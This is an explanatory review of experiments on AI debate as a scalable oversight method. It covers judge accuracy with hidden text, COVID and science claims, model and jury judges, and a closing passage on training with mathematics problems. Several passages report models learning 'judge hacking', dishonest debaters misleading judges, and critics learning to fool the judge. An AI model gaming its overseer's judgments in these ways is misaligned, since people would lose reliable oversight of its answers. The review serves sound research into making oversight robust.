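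After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The trained consultant quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. When a different model, GPT-4o, judged the same systems, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge, which is an early form of judge hacking. A four-point gain for one small model is modest, but it is some evidence that training against a judge doesn't have to make debate worse.

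### Why the early and later results differ

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for why they found a benefit when Parrish and colleagues did not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't look at the story, and a judge who can skim it may pay little attention to the debaters.

Later results make it less likely that open-ended length and judges' questions were the main causes. Khan and colleagues fixed their debates at three rounds, and human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could intervene. Arnesen and colleagues found that one-round debates helped the judge as much as two-round debates.

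The remaining explanation is access to the story, together with a difference in what the researchers compared. Parrish and colleagues gave their judges the quotations in both conditions, so they measured only what the arguments added. The later studies compared debate with direct answering, in which the judge gets no quotations, or with consultancy, in which one side chooses them all. Their main comparisons therefore include the effect of the quotations in debate's benefit. On this reading, the early and later results hardly conflict, because quotations helped in the early experiments too.

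### Evidence or refutation?

Arnesen and colleagues tested what might explain debate's gain over consultancy by adding intermediate conditions. A judge who read one consultant's case was right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when the judge assessed a case for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the two assessments. It was 75% when the judge read both cases in one transcript, though neither consultant had seen the other's case, and 77% with debate.

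Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore appeared without either side answering the other. The other two may not come from refutation either, since the debaters were also trained differently from the consultants. Arnesen and colleagues found transcripts in which one debater seemed to rebut the other, but little sign that this affected the verdicts.

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately. Their model judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Free argument therefore helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Model judges also did best after one or two rounds. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations.

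An opponent can still help the judge, however, even when the debaters mainly exchange quotations. In 74% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the human judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A consultant can quote the lines that favour the wrong answer and leave out the line that refutes them, and the judge cannot know that such a line exists. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing line. The opponent here mainly contributes another passage, much as the honest program in the digit experiment contributed another pixel.

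The human debates offer some evidence that refutation plays a larger role. Their judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, while judges in the human consultancies saw 5.8% and were less accurate, so the amount of text cannot explain the difference. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could trust a claim without much evidence if a well-informed opponent had failed to refute it. But the results would be the same if two competing debaters chose more useful passages than one consultant did.

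The debaters' skill may matter too. On a five-point scale for how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments, judges gave people an average of 2.5 and GPT-4 only 1.6. Debates between models that rarely refute each other are a poor test of whether refutation helps judges. Repeating the comparison by Arnesen and colleagues, but with skilled human debaters, would show whether judges gain more when the two sides can reply to each other.

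The questions themselves also require little refutation. A line of the text usually settles a dispute about a story, so there is no long chain of reasoning in which an error could go unnoticed. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, as one would expect with questions like these.

### When the judge can check a few facts

A verified quotation lets the judge be sure of a small part of a story that is otherwise hidden. In a small experiment from 2026, however, more checking of this kind hurt rather than helped. The experimenter had a model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

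Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It could not see the description, but it could ask an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that could see it, whether the description supported a particular assertion from the debate. The oracle could answer yes, no or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

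| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

With two queries, the larger judge made about 30 mistakes in 318 debates, compared with six when it could not check anything. The experimenter looked at the debates that the judges got right without queries but wrong with them, and found two patterns.

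In about 60% of these cases with the larger judge, the judge had checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had called it false. For example, the judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description included the payment but no mention of a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". It answered no instead, which made the honest debater look like a liar.

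The smaller judge mostly made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it checked a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the debater's answer.

In both patterns, a single answer about one detail outweighed the rest of the debate. A judge with one or two queries learns about only a tiny part of what the debaters said, which may not be the part the question depends on. With many queries, one misleading answer has less influence. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 queries, but this was in only 39 debates and could easily be luck.

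The experiment shows that partial checking can do harm, but not how much harm to expect elsewhere. Some of the damage came from a careless oracle, which a better design might fix. The larger judge's 98% accuracy with no verified evidence is also suspicious, because Khan and colleagues found that judges did worst without quotations. The wrong answers may have been implausible in themselves, but we cannot tell without a score for the judge answering directly. The dishonest debaters were also not very ruthless. In the published sample from the blockade debate, the dishonest side accepts its opponent's main figures and argues only that they matter less.

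A confirmed fact can still mislead the judge if it is irrelevant, like the grandfather's hundred million dollars. Verification establishes that a statement is accurate, but the judge has to work out whether it matters. The opposing debater is supposed to help with that, which is another reason to want debaters who are good at refutation.

### Will future overseers be missing the text too?

The main objection to this evidence is that it comes from an information gap and may not carry over to a capability gap. In the training experiment, the judge was far more capable than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues' comparison of nine tasks adds to the doubt, because debate helped most where the judge could not see the text.

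Michael and colleagues reply that missing information is a realistic part of the problem. Language models draw on far more text than any supervisor could read, and a person who asks an AI system about thousands of documents will not read them all to check the answer. On this view, the most encouraging result is that judges needed to see just 3.5% of the story. If debaters can find the few decisive passages in a large archive as well as they do in a short story, a person could supervise work on material that would take years to read.

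This defence is convincing for some kinds of work, such as establishing what people wrote about a disputed payment in a company's correspondence. The documents exist, a program can check quotations against them, and a handful of messages may settle the matter. But an equally small share of a whole scientific literature may not be enough, and Khan and colleagues leave that question open.

A debater also can't quote a text to support knowledge that comes from experience. A system that has studied a million X-rays may be right that a shadow is harmless but unable to point to anything that would convince a layperson. Its opponent can call the same shadow a tumour, and neither will have misquoted the evidence.

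## Does debate correct a judge who already holds a belief about the facts?

Debate corrects some judges who start out wrong. In two studies with human judges, it corrected about as many as a single consultant did, but it led far fewer judges to give up a correct answer. Language models that judged similar debates behaved differently from people and from one another, so they are poor substitutes for a person who has opinions about the facts.

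### Measuring beliefs before and after

Most people already have a view on whether masks stop a virus, unlike the question of why a fictional starship captain hid a message. When judges assess disputed facts, their accuracy after a debate therefore depends on what they already knew and what they had wrong, as well as on what the debate added.

A direct-answering baseline can't show whose minds the debate changed. Researchers can instead ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, and ask for both again afterwards. A judge who changes sides is then either corrected (wrong before, right after) or misled (right before, wrong after), and

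change in accuracy = share corrected − share misled

Asking judges the same questions before and after a debate may influence their answers. They might stick to their first answer for consistency, or take the second question as a hint that they were wrong. If the experimenters also ask the questions before and after a consultancy, comparing the two should largely cancel out this effect.

### Claims about COVID-19

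*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The answer key came from a dataset in which experts had checked claims against scientific articles. The researchers recruited 68 judges from a survey of 650 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work.

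GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages from a prepared collection, which included misinformation for the false side to use. The judges saw only the arguments, so the gap between them and GPT-4o was partly one of information. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

Judge accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Mainstream judges ended at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Skeptics ended at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, but that difference is not statistically significant.

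Mainstream judges and skeptics both gained about seven points from debate, though they differed in how they responded to a consultant. They also started out about equally accurate, at 64.2% for mainstream judges and 62.0% for skeptics. Someone's opinion of vaccines evidently does little to predict whether they know how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The study therefore shows that debate can help people from both groups, but it is weaker evidence that debate can correct a false claim that someone's wider outlook depends on.

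The comparison with consultancy also has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised. They weren't much better informed at the start, but their care could account for part of the ten-point gap in final accuracy.

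Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after consultancy.

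### Unfamiliar science and technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses subjects on which people's beliefs are weaker. It covers 10 scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, with 10 subtopics each. Each topic has a true and a false general belief, and each subtopic has a true and a false specific statement. For example, someone who believes that no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound will tend to doubt the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false statement that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up will sound more likely to them.

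Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debaters' advantage was a capability gap. They knew more about these subjects than the judges did, and there was no hidden document. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments across several experiments, and each participant judged only one debate or consultancy.

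In the basic debate experiment, accuracy among 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, adjusted for the number of tests). In consultancy, accuracy among 80 judges went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Judges who began with the false general belief gained the most from debate, going from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still less than half. This group was too small for its gain alone to be statistically significant.

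The overall gain of 16 points is smaller than the 28 points by which debate beat direct answering for Khan and colleagues' human judges, who could not see the story. The gain may also be partly luck, because the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing, so some recovery was likely. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The main evidence for debate is therefore how many judges changed their minds in each direction.

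The answer key is less trustworthy than the one for COVID-19. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, and no subject experts checked them. A specialist might dispute, for instance, the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which is marked as true.

Another 89 judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same topic. They had scored 50.6% on the first question and scored 58.4% on the second. These data don't establish Carro and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the adjusted p-value is 1.0 and the 95% confidence interval for the second score runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the score expected from guessing. The second score is close to the 57.6% in the basic experiment, but the true difference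 could be about 14 points in either direction.

### Corrected and misled judges

The table separates the judges whom each procedure corrected from those it misled. For the COVID-19 study it includes only mainstream judges.

| Study | Procedure | Right before | Right after | Corrected | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
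| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

In both studies, debate and consultancy corrected nearly the same share of judges and differed almost entirely in the share they misled. The exception was skeptics in the COVID-19 study, whose answers changed in statistically similar ways under both procedures.

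An honest consultant corrects people better than a debate does. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong about a COVID-19 claim, the judge switched to the correct answer 75% of the time. Mainstream judges who started out wrong did so in only 43% of debates. But when the consultant was wrong and the judge was right, about half the judges gave up the correct answer. In a debate, someone defends that answer, which is useful for oversight when nobody knows whether the AI system is honest. If the system is usually right, though, listening to it alone may be more accurate than holding a debate.

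### Judges who already trust the system

The judges in these debates didn't know which answer the AI system would have given without an assigned side. A real overseer often will know, and may have good reason to think the system is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) discuss two biases that could distort judgment in this situation. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary information. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

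Their main experiment tested open consultancy, not debate. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first said how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

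GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the suggestions scored 73% and those without them 74%, so on average neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less strongly. Their confidence in wrong answers rose after the research that was supposed to test them. Several participants explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI, and took this as support.

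Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching study, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. The simplest explanation is that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise believed the model, as the judge in OpenTrust does.

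There is little evidence on whether debate would do better. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and the older GPT-3.5, participants who could chat with the model scored 69%, and those who also read a short argument for each option scored 73%. The model alone scored 75%. A stronger test would show judges the system's own answer, tell them how often it is right, and then hold a full debate. If debate protects correct beliefs because a debater defends them, it should help most when the judge disagrees with a wrong AI, and least when the judge has already accepted the AI's mistake.

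### Model judges

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their debates. The table shows the accuracy of models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
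| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.40% | 62.80% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.20% | 58.60% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.30% | 47.50% | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points after debate and about eight after consultancy, and only the loss after consultancy was significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had little room to help and could introduce errors.

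The three small models at the bottom of the table tended to side with whichever argument they read first instead of weighing the two. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. Each debate appeared in both orders, so the averages in the table hide this.

Carro and colleagues instructed model judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, although neither change is significant. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Human judges with the false belief had improved by 24 percentage points.

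Rahman and colleagues got more encouraging results from models. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debates on COVID-19 claims, nearly the same as people. Its score rose to 78.5% when it role-played a particular participant, using that person's background and survey answers, and the debaters knew whom it was playing. They also tested 184 climate claims using only model judges. A consultant arguing for the correct answer raised accuracy and one arguing for the wrong answer lowered it sharply, while accuracy varied less with debate. However, 146 of the climate claims were true, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right about 79% of the time.

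### Would a jury do better?

Prior beliefs can lead many judges to make the same mistake. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, as Carro and colleagues report, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk.

Suppose three judges each get 5% of claims wrong. If they all get the same claims wrong, a majority vote is also wrong on 5%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7%. A debater can steer the argument towards a claim that judges get wrong, and a jury with independent errors leaves fewer such claims. But an argument with a million end points would still contain thousands of them.

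Carro and colleagues tested voting with 216 people who had already judged debates. They sorted them into 72 groups of three whose members had all read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Both gains are significant (p = .028).

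These 19-point gains overstate the improvement, since the same people improved by only 13 points individually. Majority voting tends to make a group more accurate than its members when they are usually right, and less accurate when they are usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only 42.5% of the time. Confidence weighting beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72.

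Discussing a debate didn't significantly improve people's accuracy. When small groups chatted for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two language models, and human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a statistically significant change.

Among models, discussion could reduce accuracy. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some with the true belief and some with the false one, fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy when they had to agree on an answer (p = .022). Judges in the minority switched sides 54% of the time and those in the majority 5% of the time, so discussion mostly spread the majority's view. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006). These judges also had different made-up personal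 backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the backgrounds helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference in any format, as one would expect if copies of a model share its errors.

The main theoretical reason for having a jury is to protect against judge hacking, in which a debater looks for the judges' blind spots. None of these experiments tested this protection, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and didn't know what the judges believed.

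### Can models stand in for people?

On disputed facts, similar accuracy is not enough to justify replacing human judges with models. GPT-4o and the human judges were both about 70% accurate on COVID-19 debates, but they gave the same verdict only 68% of the time. Two judges with that accuracy would agree 58% of the time even if their errors were independent. Playing a specific person made GPT-4o more accurate than the people it was imitating. That is a drawback in a substitute, because the experiment is meant to test what happens when the judge makes human mistakes.

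An instruction to believe something is also a crude substitute for a real belief. In the study by Carro and colleagues, models' first answers matched their assigned general beliefs 87% of the time, while people's first answers matched their real ones 67% of the time. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the debate gave good reasons. A model that doesn't change its answer may therefore just be following the first instruction.

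People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so an overseer could usefully set aside low-confidence verdicts. But copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so setting aside their low-confidence verdicts would discard many correct ones.

If developers plan to train AI systems on a model's verdicts, they can test that model directly, recording its answers before and after debates to see whether they become more or less accurate. If people will be the judges, experimenters can use models to try out many designs, but they need to test the promising ones on people whose beliefs they have measured beforehand.

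## Does debate help when the judge sees everything the debaters see?

Debate has helped only a little so far, and not reliably. A judge that sees everything can work on the question directly, and in the broadest comparison, judge models that read a debate did about as well as judges that answered alone. These results seem due in large part to the models and question sets researchers had available, so they are weak evidence that debate is unsuited to the subjects they tested.

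### Nine question sets, one procedure

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine question sets, using 128 questions from each. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it covers many subjects with the same procedure.

| Group | Question set | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive (judge cannot see the article) | QuALITY | Long stories |
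| | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles |
| | GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions, with an expert's explanation as the article |
| Closed (nothing hidden) | GPQA | Very hard science questions, without the explanation |
| | MMLU | School and college exam questions in many subjects |
| | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception |
| | PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles |
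| | GSM8KQA | Grade-school word problems |
| Multimodal (nothing hidden) | MMMU | College-level questions with images |

Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then a leading Google model, debated for three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. For multiple-choice questions, the experimenters generally picked a wrong option at random instead of the most tempting one. A random wrong option is easier for a judge to reject without help.

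Kenton and colleagues list coding among their subjects, but all the code is in GSM8KQA, which tests whether the judge understands a math word problem, not whether the judge can find a bug in a piece of software. A model wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem, and the experimenters ran them. The judge chooses between a program that produced the right number and one that produced a wrong number. For example, if the problem asks how many pencils Tom has left after buying 4 packs of 6 and giving away 5, one program might compute 4 × 6 − 5 and the other 4 × (6 − 5).

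The information gap also varies within the extractive group. A judge model may already be able to answer a BoolQ question from its training data. In GPQA-extractive, the article explains why the right answer is right, so the dishonest debater has to find support for a wrong answer in a text that contradicts it.

### What debate added to direct answering

Debate beat consultancy on both extractive and closed questions, which is a low bar. The table compares debate with direct answering.

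| Judge | Extractive questions | Closed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

On extractive questions, every judge did best when it could read the article. Even Gemma 7B did better with the full text than with a debate about it, so an overseer should probably read the source if they have time.

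Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on closed questions. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap. GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 gained little or nothing from debate. The best result among the four judges had a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence when four judges were tested.

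Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so on MMMU the judge and the debaters were again the same model. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly there (p = 0.11). This result is weak evidence about whether images make debate easier or harder.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. This is more surprising on closed questions than on stories, where a good quotation can settle the debate in the first round. When the judge and both debaters see the same problem, an opponent is useful mainly for finding mistakes in the other side's argument, and that takes a second round. But these debaters had not trained to use the extra rounds.

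Stronger debaters did not clearly help either. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters in a tournament and found that judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters on extractive questions, but saw little difference on closed ones. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* also reports little difference between stronger and weaker debaters, using 100 grade-school problems, four judges and seven debaters, and no consistent gain from debate over direct answering. In a small test on such problems, however, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the reward for honesty was stronger when debaters were more persuasive. The most encouraging trend from the reading experiments, that judges are more accurate with stronger debaters, may therefore depend on hiding the text from the judge.

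### When the model chooses its own answer

A developer who trains a model with debate would normally let the model choose an answer before debating. The judge then needs to reward right answers more often than wrong ones.

Kenton and colleagues studied this by re-sorting their existing transcripts. They treated the answer Pro 1.5 gave when asked directly as the model's own choice. For open consultancy, they kept only the transcripts in which the consultant had argued for that answer. For open debate, they called the debater who defended that answer the protagonist, and its opponent was assigned the other option. The model's choice was right on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones.

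In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they sided with the protagonist a little less often when it was right and much less often when it was wrong.

Overall judge accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. (Apart from the 84%, these numbers are invented.)

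accuracy with consultancy = 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 ≈ 77%

accuracy with debate = 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.6 ≈ 77%

The accuracies are equal, but debate rewards right answers twice as often as wrong ones, while consultancy rewards both equally often. Training on consultancy's verdicts would therefore reinforce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. On the extractive questions, open consultancy produced higher accuracy than open debate, even though it was worse at catching errors.

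With debate, these judges lost a little accuracy when the model was right and gained a lot when it was wrong, so they were telling right answers from wrong ones to some extent. If debate had only made them trust the model less across the board, the loss would have been as large as the gain.

They may have done so using their own knowledge, though. When two arguments conflict, a judge can fall back on its own opinion, which on closed questions was about as accurate as its verdict after a debate. The open-role comparison doesn't include direct answering, so it shows that open debate is a safer training signal than open consultancy, but not that it is safer than rewarding the model for agreeing with the judge's unaided answer.

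### Earlier attempts with GPT-4

Before they settled on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debates with nothing hidden from the judge. They tested ten question sets with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. On every set except TruthfulQA, debate did worse than the best of several ways of asking a single model. They also had Claude 2, a weaker model, judge debates between GPT-4 debaters on MMLU, and it did no better than when it answered alone.

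Dan Valentine, a co-author, later explained why debate between copies of the same model was hard to make useful. When GPT-4 could already answer most of the questions, reading a debate mostly added noise to its decision. On harder question sets such as GPQA, where GPT-4 alone scored below 40%, the debaters didn't know enough to make a good case for the right answer.

Valentine doesn't consider these failures strong evidence against debate, since the team spent only a few weeks on the experiments and trained no debaters. He also points out that oversight requires a weaker judge to learn from stronger debaters, not a model to improve its own answers by debating itself. He proposed having GPT-5 debate before a GPT-4 judge, with nothing hidden from the judge, on questions that GPT-5 answers much better than GPT-4. He would think less of debate if the judge did no better than it did alone.

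Carro and colleagues came close to this test with debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate did not make GPT-4o a better judge, but GPT-4o had little room to improve.

### Experts that really disagree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) used much harder questions. They came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines) and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to be at the limit of what AI systems can answer. One pair of experts was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was the open models GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

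Both experts first answered each question independently, and Jiang and colleagues kept the 620 cases in which exactly one expert was right. In the debates, each expert defended its own answer for five turns, so neither had to argue for something it had rejected. The alternative, which they call disagreement resolution, works differently:

1. Each expert reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree.
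2. It reconsiders the question in light of the crux, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other expert's.
3. It writes a new argument. The exchange ends when the experts agree, or after five turns.
4. The judge reads the transcript and answers the question.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over both pairs of experts and both judges. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case from each expert, and the experts do not interact.

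| Questions | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24 | 56 | 57 | 71 | 63 |
| SuperGPQA | 17 | 59 | 52 | 66 | 69 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17 | 55 | 38 | 49 | 62 |
| All | 20 | 57 | 49 | 62 | 65 |

Jiang and colleagues report that judges scored an average of 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate, a difference of 12.9 percentage points. A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in a debate, because debate narrows the options down to two, one of which is right. On average, then, the arguments themselves added nothing, and the narrowing explains why judges scored higher with debate than the 20% they scored alone. Gemma 3 4B never scored above 52% with debate. GPT-4o-mini scored between 64% and 69% in three of its six combinations of experts and questions, and between 33% and 42% in the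 other three.

It's doubtful that disagreement resolution is better oversight. The experts ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Much like the judge in OpenTrust, it decided very little itself, and accuracy depended almost entirely on which expert gave way. Always believing the better expert of each pair would have scored slightly higher, although an overseer might not know which expert was better.

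Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest and say that neither procedure protects against dishonest ones. Their method is therefore closer to multiagent debate, in which models help one another reach a better answer. The method could be useful when two systems make honest mistakes, but a judge that accepts any consensus would also accept a false one.

Disagreement resolution's advantage also depended on having a weak judge. In a comparison that used one pair of experts and grouped judges by ability, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate for the weakest group, but debate was ahead by about 3 points for the two stronger groups.

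### Why debate added so little

One explanation is that these experiments lacked a usable capability gap, in which the debaters know something the judge doesn't but the judge can still follow their arguments. In language models, knowledge and the ability to follow an argument tend to rise together. Gemma 7B had the most to learn from the debates but couldn't make use of them, while Pro 1.5 could follow its own arguments but had little to learn from them. In people the two can be separate, since a good lawyer may reason as well as a chemist and know no chemistry. This explanation attributes the results to the choice of judges and debaters rather than the subject of the questions. A suitable gap can exist even between models, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat open consultancy in three of five pairings of newer models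 on code and logic puzzles.

Poor judging is another feature of the setup. Kenton and colleagues found direct evidence of it when they read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had decided wrongly. These puzzles give a list of facts and rules, such as that Fae is a cat, and ask whether something follows, such as that Fae is not herbivorous. The judge must choose between a valid chain of reasoning and the same chain with statements negated. In 11 of the 12 debates, the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge failed to use it. In those cases the debaters did what the theory requires, but the judge failed at the final check, which the theory assumes it gets right.

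Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, more so in debates than under the other procedures. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models get much more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and suggest training them to judge, which might help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding either made no significant difference to their accuracy or reduced it.

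The debaters' honesty, which researchers also blame, doesn't explain why debate failed to help. Debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, but conceding makes the judge's task easier, so it should make debate look better than it really is. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the experts defended answers they had chosen themselves, and debate still did no better than chance.

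Many of the question sets were also too easy. GPT-4 alone was right more than 70% of the time on each of the first ten sets that Khan and colleagues tried, and random wrong options probably made Kenton and colleagues' questions easier too. Hard questions with reliable answers are still scarce. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available sets for their 2026 study and found that in most of them, either models had already mastered the questions or the answer key contained too many errors. But easy questions can't explain the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose judges scored about 20% alone.

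The subject matters more in the 12 wrong TruthfulQA verdicts that Kenton and colleagues also read. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer, as a debater could with the question of whether a tomato is a fruit. Two came from weak arguments by the honest debater, two from an inattentive judge and one from a logical error. The last question was impossible to decide without outside evidence. Better models might avoid the mistakes in reasoning and attention, but they can't give an ambiguous question a single right answer. Even if a good debate brought out the ambiguity, the answer key would still count only one reading as correct.

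Subjects also differ in whether the judge can check the point that decides a debate. In a logic puzzle, the honest debater can point to one step, and the judge can check it using only what is on the page. The answer to a GPQA question may instead depend on whether two chemicals react under certain conditions, which the judge can't check without a textbook or an experiment.

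## What do mathematics problems show about training AI systems by debate?

In training on mathematics problems, a critic can keep an AI system from learning to fool its judge, but the critic may learn to fool the judge instead. In the most successful experiment so far, accuracy rose and stayed high, but only because the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

### Why mathematics suits training experiments

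A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so researchers can reward a model using only the judge's verdicts and keep the answer key for monitoring training. If the judge approves more solutions over time while fewer of them match the key, the model is learning judge hacking. Essays have no answer key, so researchers would see only the rising approval, which would look like progress.

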